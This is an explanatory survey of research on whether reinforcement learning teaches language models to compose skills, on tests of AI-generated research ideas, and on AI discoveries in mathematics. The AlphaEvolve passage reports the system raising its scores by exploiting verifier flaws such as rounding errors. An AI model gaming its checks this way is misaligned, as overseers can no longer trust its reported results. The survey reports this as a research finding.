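Practising single skills does not always teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single skills with training on combinations. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might ask it to make the same insertion, then delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The reward depends only on whether the model's final list is correct.

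Models trained only on single operations usually got better at those operations, but not reliably at sequences of them. Models trained on sequences got better at sequences and did about as well on single operations as the first group. Training on sequences had the largest advantage on tasks that split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. The main model, with four billion parameters, could perform each step of these tasks almost perfectly even before training. Further training on single steps left its accuracy on the longer tasks close to zero, while training on whole tasks improved it a great deal. Even then, accuracy fell sharply as the problems got longer.

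He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with two bounds. If a model gets 1% of single steps wrong, it fails on at most 30% of 30-step tasks, provided those tasks present the same situations as the single-step training did. But a long task also creates situations that rarely or never occur in single-step training, such as having two results ready to merge, and the 1% error rate may not hold there. The second bound relies on the fact that a wrong first step usually makes the final answer wrong. A model that rarely fails on whole tasks must therefore rarely fail on the kinds of step that come first.

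This also suggests why single-step training worked better for Wang and colleagues. Their longer problems repeated one kind of operation, and making steps more reliable helps most when failures come from errors in individual steps. In He and colleagues' branching tasks, the steps were already reliable, but coordinating them was difficult.

Other researchers had already reported that RLVR could teach a model to combine skills it had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues used functions that transform strings of letters. If *g* doubles every letter and *f* reverses a string, then *f*(*g*(cat)) is "ttaacc". The model first learned what each function did. RLVR on problems that nested two functions then taught it to solve new nestings, including deeper ones than it had practised. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a new skill, because knowing the individual functions had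 not been enough to solve nested problems.

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to ordinary mathematics problems. In one example, *X* is the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, *Y* is 6 less than *X*, and the model must simplify 2((5*p* + *Y*) − 2*p* · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6*p* − 9). The values of *n* are 2 and 5, so *X* is 7, *Y* is 1 and the answer is 16*p* − 31. A program can check that answer without looking at the intermediate steps.

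They trained one set of models on single problems and another on pairs linked in this way, then tested both on chains of three. The scores are the average accuracy of single attempts.

| Model size | RLVR on single problems | RLVR on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, and neither set had practised problems of this length, but they don't prove that the models learned a new skill. The smallest model could already solve 40% of the three-part problems after training on single-part ones. If success on each part is independent and equally likely, its two scores correspond to success rates of about 74% and 89% per part, so the whole gain could come from solving each part more reliably.

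Two further tests suggest that linking the problems helps because the model has to find an intermediate result and use it. On six standard benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% after RLVR on single problems and 30.3% after RLVR on the same number of linked pairs. The average fell to 24.8% when Xu and colleagues put the two problems side by side without linking them, and it was 28.0% when they told the model the first answer.

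### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Nearly all these experiments use a training method called GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A set of eight attempts almost always includes both right and wrong answers when the model solves the problem half the time, but only about 8% of sets do when it solves the problem 1% of the time.

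As a model improves, fewer of its training problems remain hard enough to learn from. In one run by Xu and colleagues, the model soon got every attempt right on about 75% of the 12,000 training problems, which left some 3,000 to learn from. Linking easy problems makes them hard enough to be useful again, and 12,000 problems form about 144 million ordered pairs. Recombination can thus supply new training material from a fixed stock of human-written problems.

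At the other extreme, a model may never solve a combined problem and so never get a reward for combining. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, ran into something like this with a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their problems used arithmetic that wraps around at 11, so that 10 + 10 is 9, and they renamed the numbers to keep the model from relying on memory. In one problem, the model has to start with e10 (the new name for 7), add e2 (3), add e8 (10) and multiply by e5 (4), which gives e2 (3). In other problems, the model is given the result and has to work out the starting number.

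Combined problems linked several separate problems, with the answer to one feeding into the next. RLVR on problems with three to five parts substantially improved the model if it had already seen worked examples with two parts, but not if it had seen only separate problems, even though it had the skills needed for each part.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. The difference may be due to the starting difficulty. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for nesting two functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started RLVR with at least three parts. A model that occasionally links two skills by luck may almost never link three, leaving nothing to reward. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both experiments with the same model and starting length.

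In the same study, the gains from RLVR depended on what the models had seen beforehand. One group had seen examples of working both forwards and backwards through a calculation, with each method used about equally often on both types of problem. RLVR taught these models which method suited which type, and their accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to about 96%. Models that had seen only forward working went from 57% to 58%. They never discovered the backward method, even though it would have earned them more reward.

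Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model to help with problems that were too hard for the model being trained. Their test problems came mostly from mathematics competitions and might ask, for example, how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy some condition. In each of three rounds, the model made 256 attempts at every training problem. The teacher then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. The model first learned to imitate these solutions and then went through RLVR on problems chosen to suit its new level.

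Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and the trained model solved the problem in 226 of them. But the trained models also failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded, leaving 350 failures in total.

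This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can solve, but it doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had found that distillation could do so. Cai and colleagues compared only the base models, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions alone. A system at the frontier of research would also have no stronger teacher to learn from.

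Their findings for ordinary RLVR are more of a challenge to Yue and colleagues, because the results vary widely around the average. On one set of problems, a Llama model's pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. On another, a Qwen model's pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7% without help from a teacher. So RLVR does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

### When a final reward can teach the right steps

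Some success is necessary for learning, but it does not guarantee that the model learns the right steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed a simplified model that already has all the skills it needs and only has to learn which to use at each step. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as

*ρ* = (chance of a correct final answer if the model uses the skill there) / (chance if it does not).

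If using the skill gives a 30% chance of success and not using it gives 10%, *ρ* is 3 and training makes the model more likely to use the skill at that step. If *ρ* is below 1, training makes the model less likely to use the skill, even when it is part of the only method that always works.

They prove that RLVR finds the right sequence if, throughout training, every correct choice has a ratio of at least 1 + *α*, for some positive *α*, and every wrong choice has a ratio below 1. The number of training rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in the chain. The ratio condition holds, for example, when each wrong step halves the chance of success, because correcting a step then doubles that chance, however long the chain is.

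In other problems, a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. Suppose a model reads a string of ones and minus ones and has to discover which positions to multiply together. If it gets even one position wrong, its answer is right only half the time. If there are 30 positions and the model starts by choosing at random, *α* is about one in 537 million, and learning takes impractically long.

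A weak base model can also learn the wrong method. Barzilai and colleagues construct a two-step problem with two choices at each step. Making the better choice at both steps always succeeds, making the worse choice at both succeeds half the time, and mixing them always fails. If the model makes the better choice with probability *p* at each step, then choosing it at one step leads to success with probability *p*, because the other step has to match. The worse choice leads to success with probability (1 − *p*)/2. The better choice is therefore more likely to succeed only if *p* is above one third. A model that starts with *p* at 40% reaches perfect accuracy, while one that starts at 20% gets stuck at 50% accuracy.

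AI research probably contains problems of both kinds. Many improvements to a training procedure help on their own, so a system can find them one at a time. But some changes help only when combined. For example, removing the recurrent network from a translation model takes away its main source of information about word order, and the transformer needed position signals to restore that information. A laboratory that rewarded only immediate gains could have rejected removing the network before trying it with position signals.

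The theory assumes that every skill already exists and that training never changes how each skill works. It therefore describes when models can learn to recombine skills through RLVR, but does not cover conceptual invention.

### Choosing what to combine

In most of these experiments, the problem specifies which operations to perform and in what order, but researchers have to work that out for themselves. A number puzzle called Countdown is closer to research in this respect. The player has to reach a target using each of a few given numbers exactly once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

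Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. For one model, they excluded every training puzzle built on the pattern *A*/*B* + *C*, including longer versions such as *A*/*B* + *C* + *D*. The model still learned to use these patterns, the short one before the longer ones. In the main runs, the models also improved on puzzles larger than those they had trained on. Within 32 attempts, they solved about 70% of five-number puzzles and over 40% of six-number ones.

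The base model could already write expressions with the missing patterns, but it rarely used them for puzzles they would solve, even with 512 times the training budget. RLVR improved the model's judgement of when a pattern applies, which is close to the ability a researcher needs when choosing among known techniques. Park and colleagues deliberately leave open whether this is a new skill or the strengthening of a very weak one.

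Some patterns remained difficult, such as dividing one number by an expression containing the other three. For example, 8/(3 − 8/3) makes 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3. The model has to write "8 divided by" before it has worked out the expression that follows, so it must plan ahead. When the smallest model wrote a division with one number on the left and three on the right, it was correct 61% of the time. With two numbers on each side, it was correct 88% of the time. For the largest model, the figures were 80% and 91%.

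Combining methods can also mean changing them, which is harder than carrying an answer from one to the next. OMEGA, the benchmark on which Sun and colleagues found little improvement in combining skills and hardly any in finding new strategies, requires this. In one problem, the solver must find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The answer is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that just applied its practised methods for whole-number factors and real roots in turn would miss it. The solver has to see that the method for whole numbers also works for polynomials, or factorise both polynomials another way.

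This may be why the results for OMEGA look so much worse than those for *Composition-RL*, where one answer simply feeds into the next problem. The training also differed. Sun and colleagues rewarded only separate skills, which He and colleagues later found to be the less effective choice. Models trained on merged problems might do better on new merged problems, but the OMEGA result doesn't show whether they would.

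### From small models to frontier systems

Few of these findings directly contradict each other. Yue and colleagues ask whether the base model ever produces a solution, while Wang and colleagues ask whether it does so often enough to be useful. RLVR can make solutions frequent enough to be useful even if the base model already produced them occasionally. Most experiments that found new combinations either rewarded models directly for combining skills or gave them examples of it. Those that found little gain often rewarded skills separately or started with problems the model may almost never have solved. The main remaining conflict is between Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who used different tasks and models.

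It is uncertain how well the findings carry over to frontier systems. The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Some training runs were also very short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues for at most 1,000.

Some of the obstacles should matter less for a frontier system. Human text contains many multi-step solutions, so a frontier system has seen far more examples of combining skills than the small model of Krishnamurthy and colleagues needed. A stronger base model also sometimes solves harder problems by chance, and in the theory of Barzilai and colleagues, a better starting point can turn certain failure into success. Merging methods, or finding a strategy that nobody has demonstrated, might not get easier in the same way.

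The experiments show no clear trend with model size. In *Composition-RL*, the benefit on standard tests was largest for the 30-billion-parameter model, but that model uses only part of its network at a time and had done unusually badly with ordinary RLVR. In Countdown, going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised success on six-number puzzles only from 41% to 45%. Outsiders usually can't repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison with the leading systems, because it requires the base model, which the companies rarely release.

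Even if each round of RLVR only strengthens what a model can already do, several rounds may extend its abilities much further than one. Suppose a model succeeds at each of two skills 1% of the time. It then solves a problem that needs both once in 10,000 attempts, which is too rare for practical training. If RLVR on the separate skills raises each to 50%, the model solves the combined problem 25% of the time, often enough to train on it. The model can then use that solution as a step in solving a harder problem. This works only as long as a verifier can check solutions at each new level and there are problems of intermediate difficulty to train on.

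## Tests of whether models can produce new research ideas

In the training experiments, pass@k could detect that a model solved a problem once in a hundred attempts, because a program checked every answer. The chance that a model proposes one particular research idea is usually far too small to measure by repeated sampling, and no program can recognise a good idea that nobody has had yet. Some researchers instead test models on papers that appeared after the models were trained. Others ask experts to rate the models' proposals or carry them out.

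### Priced Guidance

Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measure how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a paper it has never seen. Their method resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model under test, called the generator, asks a multiple-choice question about the hidden idea and gives each possible answer a probability. A second language model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and picks an answer. If the generator gave that answer a probability of *p*, it pays

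−log₂ *p* bits.

An answer with a probability of one half adds one bit to the total, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. The generator receives nothing from the guide except its choice of answers. After as many questions as it needs, the generator submits an idea, and a third model judges the idea by comparing it with the summary. An idea that the judge accepts only some of the time adds more bits. If it passes two readings out of three, for example, it adds another 0.58 bits. The total number of bits is *K*.

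Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, the 2015 image-recognition network whose layers add their input to their output. The probabilities are made up for the example:

1. The generator asks which field the idea belongs to, and gives language processing 45%, robotics 25% and computer vision 30%.
2. The guide picks computer vision, which costs −log₂ 0.30 = 1.74 bits.
3. Two more questions narrow the idea down and bring the total to 7.38 bits.
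4. The generator submits the idea of adding shortcuts around layers, and the judge accepts it.

If the generator had no guide and picked its own answers at random, according to the probabilities it stated, it would pick the same three answers and reach the same idea with a probability of 2^(−7.38), or about once in 167 runs. Its unaided chance of reaching the idea is at least that high, because other series of answers can also lead to it.

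The price varies from run to run, so the theorem uses averages, written E:

chance of unaided success ≥ E[2^(−*K*)] ≥ 2^(−E[*K*]).

If a model needs *K* bits of guidance on average, its chance of succeeding unaided is at least 2^(−*K*). The last expression can be much too pessimistic because it gives too little weight to runs that need little guidance. If half the runs need 10 bits and half need 30, the average of 20 bits gives a bound of about one in a million, but the middle expression gives about one in 2,000.

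### Results on 87 papers

Wen and colleagues used 87 papers that had topped a daily list of AI papers on the website Hugging Face between May and early September 2026. They checked for papers that any of the models could recall from the title. An idea passed if it matched the paper's central object and how it worked, even if the wording differed. The table gives the median price for several of the models and for an ensemble that picks one of three models at random.

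| Generator | Median price | Lower bound on the unaided chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 69.9 bits | 1 in 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70.4 bits | 1 in 1.6 × 10^21 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 71.6 bits | 1 in 3.6 × 10^21 |
| GLM 5.3 (open weights) | 102.4 bits | 1 in 6.7 × 10^30 |
| Ensemble of the first three | 55.8 bits | 1 in 6 × 10^16 |

Choosing among three models adds at most 1.58 bits, and the ensemble's median is 14.1 bits below that of the best single model. Combining two runs of Opus 5 saved only about 2 bits on an earlier set of papers, so most of the gain probably comes from different models needing fewer bits for different ideas.

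At odds of 1 in 6 × 10^16, a system that produced a million ideas a second would need about 2,000 years to expect one match. Wen and colleagues warn against treating this as a threshold for useful work, because the odds concern one particular target. A model can write a good paragraph despite having had almost no chance of writing those exact words, since many other paragraphs would have been just as good. Similarly, a laboratory can use any worthwhile idea, and the study doesn't estimate how many there are.

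Opus 5's successful runs needed an average of 72.2 bits of information, and the breakdown is more informative about recombination than the total. Finding the right topic on a fixed map of deep learning took 11.6 bits, and finding the type of contribution took 3.5. Identifying keywords, which are concepts missing from the generator's draft, took 43.7. When none of its suggested phrases was right, the generator could guess the first two letters of the missing one. It needed such hints for a fifth of the keywords, but they accounted for 45% of the bits used for keywords.

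One of the earlier papers, SkillNet, proposes a shared library of skills for AI agents. Fable 5 needed 11.9 bits to identify the field and 32.8 to reach the idea of a reusable skill library. By 48.2 bits it had a shared hub in which a language model checks the contributions. It still lacked one concept, an ontology that records how the skills relate, and passed at 64.1 bits. All of these concepts are familiar. The models seem to have had more trouble thinking of the right parts than fitting them together, though a keyword such as "ontology" also gives some information about how the parts fit.

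The report on the Kimi K3 language model was the only paper for which no model passed even a looser standard. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the number of new techniques the report combines. That makes sense, because the bits required for unrelated ideas add up, so five ideas that require 20 bits each would require 100 bits together.

Training after the imitation stage made a large difference. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a base model, but on the earlier papers and under the looser standard, the median was 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 and 53.4 bits for GLM 5.3. This drop raises the bound on the unaided chance by a factor of more than 100 trillion. It is evidence that a base model does not fix how often good ideas turn up, although part of the improvement may come from GLM 5.3 having learned to ask better questions.

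Every target in this test is an idea that people had and other people liked. A model with better ideas than any human would get no credit for them, so a good result can show that a model is catching up with human researchers but not that it has overtaken them. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test also doesn't measure whether a model knows which ideas will work.

They compare their method with benchmarks that supply hints without measuring how much information the hints contain. In GIANTS, a 2026 benchmark, a model receives two parent papers and must produce the insight that a later paper drew from them. This tests recombination directly, but the model doesn't have to find the two papers itself. Specifying two papers out of 10,000 takes about 26 bits, nearly half the median number of bits the ensemble needed.

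### Blind comparisons with human ideas

The first large comparison of models' research ideas with experts' used much weaker models. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one idea each about ways of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics and ranked them. After a language model had rewritten all the proposals in the same style, 79 experts reviewed them without knowing whether a person or the system had written each one.

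The reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to put down to chance. They rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of them to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

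Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct. In growth models like Jones's, progress depends on the number of independent draws. If the values of ideas are exponentially distributed, the best of 4,000 draws averages 8.9 times the mean value and the best of 200 averages 5.9 times, so repetition would lower the value of this system's best idea by about a third.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the model and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

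| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | Model ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance, so the experiment casts doubt on the model's early advantage without showing that the human ideas were better. One likely reason for the drop is that the system had picked a few ideas out of thousands by how well they read, which favours ideas that sound better than they are.

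Ideas' scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. This is a problem for the critic in Gwern's daydreaming loop, which evaluates ideas without executing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the scores themselves are weak evidence of what a 2026 system would achieve.

### How often proposals repeat existing papers

An idea can also seem new because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it comes from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 model-written proposals and papers were copied and to look for the sources. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matched earlier work point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works.

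The earlier papers' authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases in which those authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. Two of the 12 were among the four example proposals that Si and colleagues published with their 2024 study. One of the two reworded a method from a 2023 paper, replacing "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph".

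Gupta and Pruthi count both scores as plagiarism because the documents did not credit their sources, but the difference between the scores matters for the question of recombination. Seven of the 12 confirmed cases were direct copies and so contained no new idea. The other five combined earlier methods, which can produce something new and useful even if the author should have cited the sources.

The audit included no human proposals, so it can't show whether models copy more than people do. Telling the experts to expect copying may also have raised the scores. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more.

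Automatic checks did badly at detecting unoriginal ideas. The idea generator's own filter, which searched a database of papers, removed only about 1% of proposals. In a separate test on paraphrased papers, GPT-4o recognised 89% of the copies when given the original, but 69% when it had to search for the original. The commercial checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies it received. A research system that relied on checks like these would sometimes run experiments on ideas that others had already tested.

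### Judging whether a question is open

Newer models can make the opposite mistake and understate how new an idea is. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a 2026 conference on language modelling. The models could search for earlier papers but could not see the one that answered the question. When asked to answer yes or no to whether anyone had studied each question, GPT-6 Astra correctly said no for 98% of them. In ordinary answers to the same questions, it plainly said the question was unstudied only 8% of the time. Usually it conceded that the question was open but described related work as having covered most of it.

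All 40 questions were open, so a model that always said no would have scored 100%. But the models could tell open questions from those researchers had already answered, with 89 to 99% accuracy on a larger set that mixed the two. All six leading systems were 30 to 90 percentage points less clear in ordinary answers than in yes-or-no judgements. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but tended to have larger gaps between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

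Closely related work seems to cause the hedging. In a test with a fixed list of papers for each question, Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the yes-or-no judgements changed little. The models also overstated what papers covered. On the 40 conference questions, they claimed 43 times that a paper had nearly answered the question, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When the models checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

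A new combination of known techniques nearly always closely resembles published work, so this habit would make it sound old. Zyskind cites a case in which a model dismissed a new combination after finding its components in separate papers. But the practical harm may be limited. When other models read the hedged answers and advised on whether to pursue the project, they often asked for an explanation of what was new but almost never recommended giving up.

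Zyskind found a simple fix. Building each answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgement and its separate checks of the cited papers raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. How the question is asked also matters for a critic like the one in Gwern's loop. When the models estimated the probability that someone had already studied a question, they ranked a studied question above an open one 84% of the time. Their novelty scores ordered such pairs correctly only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. These results don't show whether an open question is worth answering.

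### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

If models mostly suggest what the field would soon think of anyway, one remedy is to search elsewhere on purpose. This is what Artiles and colleagues wanted their 273 "idea atoms" for. They trained one small model to score how coherent a set of three atoms is, based on which atoms occur together in papers. Another scores how available it is, meaning how close it lies to the past work of a group of existing authors. They put both scores on the same scale and rank each set by

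(1 − *β*) × coherence − *β* × availability.

The search favours sets that resemble existing papers when *β* = 0, and sets that no group of authors is well placed to think of when *β* = 1. To generate ideas, the search used *β* = 0.7, and a language model then turned each chosen set into a proposal.

To test whether the scores predict real research, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and ranked all 1.14 million possible sets of three atoms. With *β* = 0, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 sets that appeared in 2025 papers, against about 21 for a random list. But 733 of those 762 had also appeared in earlier papers. The list therefore included only 29 of the 1,411 sets that were new in 2025, against 12 expected by chance. Raising *β* to 0.4 increased the 29 to 40.

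The system was far better at predicting which old combinations would return than which new ones would appear. Its best list contained one new combination for every 250 entries. The other entries aren't necessarily bad ideas, since a year is a short time to try them.

The proposals were more varied than those of ordinary models. By a standard measure of diversity, 300 of them were as diverse as 225 completely different ideas, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.7 when it produced each idea separately. Claude's figure rose to 198 when it produced all 300 in one go, which removed much of the difference.

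The evidence on quality is thinner. Ten human raters gave ideas from the system and from Claude the same average score, 4.03, and ideas from random sets of atoms 3.75. Each method received only ten ratings. An automated pipeline then ran preliminary experiments on the ideas and wrote reports, and a language model compared the reports, ranking the system slightly ahead of Claude and the random sets clearly last. The experiments revealed weaknesses that were hard to see on paper, as also happened when Si and colleagues had people carry out ideas.

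Artiles and colleagues state that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature, so it could not invent new ones. Their results support the view that recombination can produce varied and plausible proposals.

### Models trained only on old text

Hassabis has proposed testing whether a model with a 1911 knowledge cut-off could make a larger step, the discovery of general relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to forget later discoveries doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of them, so researchers have to train a model from scratch on old text.

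The largest such model in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they ask whether such models could arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 description of a computing machine, but they report a more modest result. They showed models of this kind a few example computer programs and asked for new ones. The models solved only very simple problems, with one-line programs or small changes to an example. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The decoder was a small but real extension of the examples by a model that had read nothing about digital computers.

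GPT-1900 is closer to Hassabis's test. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer trained it on 22 billion tokens (pieces of words) from before 1900 and then on physics texts. Reinforcement learning then trained it to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for evidence from the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

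Explaining why the old theory fails is an important step, but Planck also had to propose that energy comes in fixed amounts. Someone who already knew about the discovery also chose which observations the model should consider. In terms of Priced Guidance, the model was given that choice instead of having to make it itself. Finding the few results that matter among thousands may be much of the work.

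Training text with a 1911 cut-off would include special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that free fall is equivalent to weightlessness. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists this equivalence principle among the starting points of his work on relativity. A model like talkie might still miss the idea, because talkie's training text is mainly English and Einstein published in German.

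Success would be hard to trust without a careful check for leaks of later knowledge. Despite filtering, information about Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War got into talkie. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train it to hold conversations, which they acknowledge shapes its behaviour in ways that don't fit the period.

Failure would also be hard to interpret, because these models are weak. GPT-1900 has only about 3.3 billion parameters, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Scans of old books also contain many errors. In one experiment by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less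 capable than current systems.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI systems someday pass such tests but still find no comparable new theory, the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories could be too complex or impossible to test. Another explanation would be that rediscovery is easier, since the test's designers know the answer and can keep adjusting the training and the questions until the model finds it.

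### The claim of a "Novelty Horizon"

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models cannot get beyond their training data at all. By their definition, a task lies beyond a model's Novelty Horizon if at least one of three conditions holds:

- it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the region one can reach by averaging training examples;
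- it requires causal reasoning that is not contained in the correlations the model has learned;
- it concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the training data ends.

The condition about averaging excludes far too much. Applying it requires representing each text as a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in space. If the vectors are all scaled to the same length, as they commonly are, the points lie on the surface of a sphere. An average of different points on a sphere always falls inside it, so any text that doesn't coincide with a training example, even a routine new email, is outside the hull and would count as beyond the horizon.

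The condition about dates is also too strict. It implies that a model cannot produce any theory published after its cut-off, even one that follows from facts the model already has. Artiles and colleagues built their system only from papers published before 2025, yet its top 1% of combinations included some that first appeared in 2025 papers. AI systems have also proved mathematical statements whose proofs did not appear in any training text.

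The experiment behind the claim tested whether a language model could generate realistic measurements, which is a narrower task than producing research ideas. Kimuya and colleagues had the model write programs to generate measurements from an electrical circuit with diodes, and compared the output with real measurements. The generated voltages and currents fitted Ohm's law almost perfectly, whereas the real ones deviated from it because instruments are noisy. Giving the model a full description of the procedure didn't help, and the generated data also missed the voltage range in which the diodes change the circuit's behaviour.

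This is a good reason not to accept a model's invented data as evidence. But a human physicist couldn't have written down the correct readings from a description of the circuit either, because the noise in a particular instrument has to be measured. The model lacked an observation that it could have made if it had been able to run the circuit.

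## AI discoveries in mathematics and algorithms, case by case

A proof doesn't require physical measurements, so a system that can only read and compute is at less of a disadvantage in mathematics than in physics. Computers can also check many mathematical results with little computation. Most of the best-known AI discoveries are in mathematics, and for some of them mathematicians can identify which ideas came from earlier work.

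### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch in December 2023. The system searched for computer programs by repeating a loop:

1. A person writes a program with one function left open, along with a scoring program that measures how good the result is.
2. FunSearch picks some of the best versions of the function so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model writes a new version.
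4. The scoring program runs it. FunSearch keeps the version if it works and discards it if it fails.

FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each direction without any three of them forming a line. The four-dimensional version corresponds to the card game Set, where up to 20 of the 81 cards can lie on the table without a valid set. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points. The largest known collection had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

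The human-written part of the program went through the points in order of priority and added each one unless it completed a line. The language model wrote only the function that set the priorities, so it added a new ordering to an existing greedy method. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked on the project, said he learned something from reading the programs. In a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one program's output, restricted the search to symmetric solutions and got a better result.

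AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, using the same loop with Google's stronger Gemini models, and could rewrite whole programs. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three co-authors later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting flaws in the verifier, such as rounding errors, so the verifier's quality mattered a great deal.

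Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own AI training. The system made one piece of matrix multiplication code 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so that code must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. A new scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These changes save a lot of money, but it would take 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time. The changes were also easier to test than most ideas for improving a model, because a computer can time a piece of code almost immediately.

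### Erdős problems, found and solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than 1,100 problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Such searches save mathematicians time, but they are not discoveries, because each answer was already complete in a single paper, unlike Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis.

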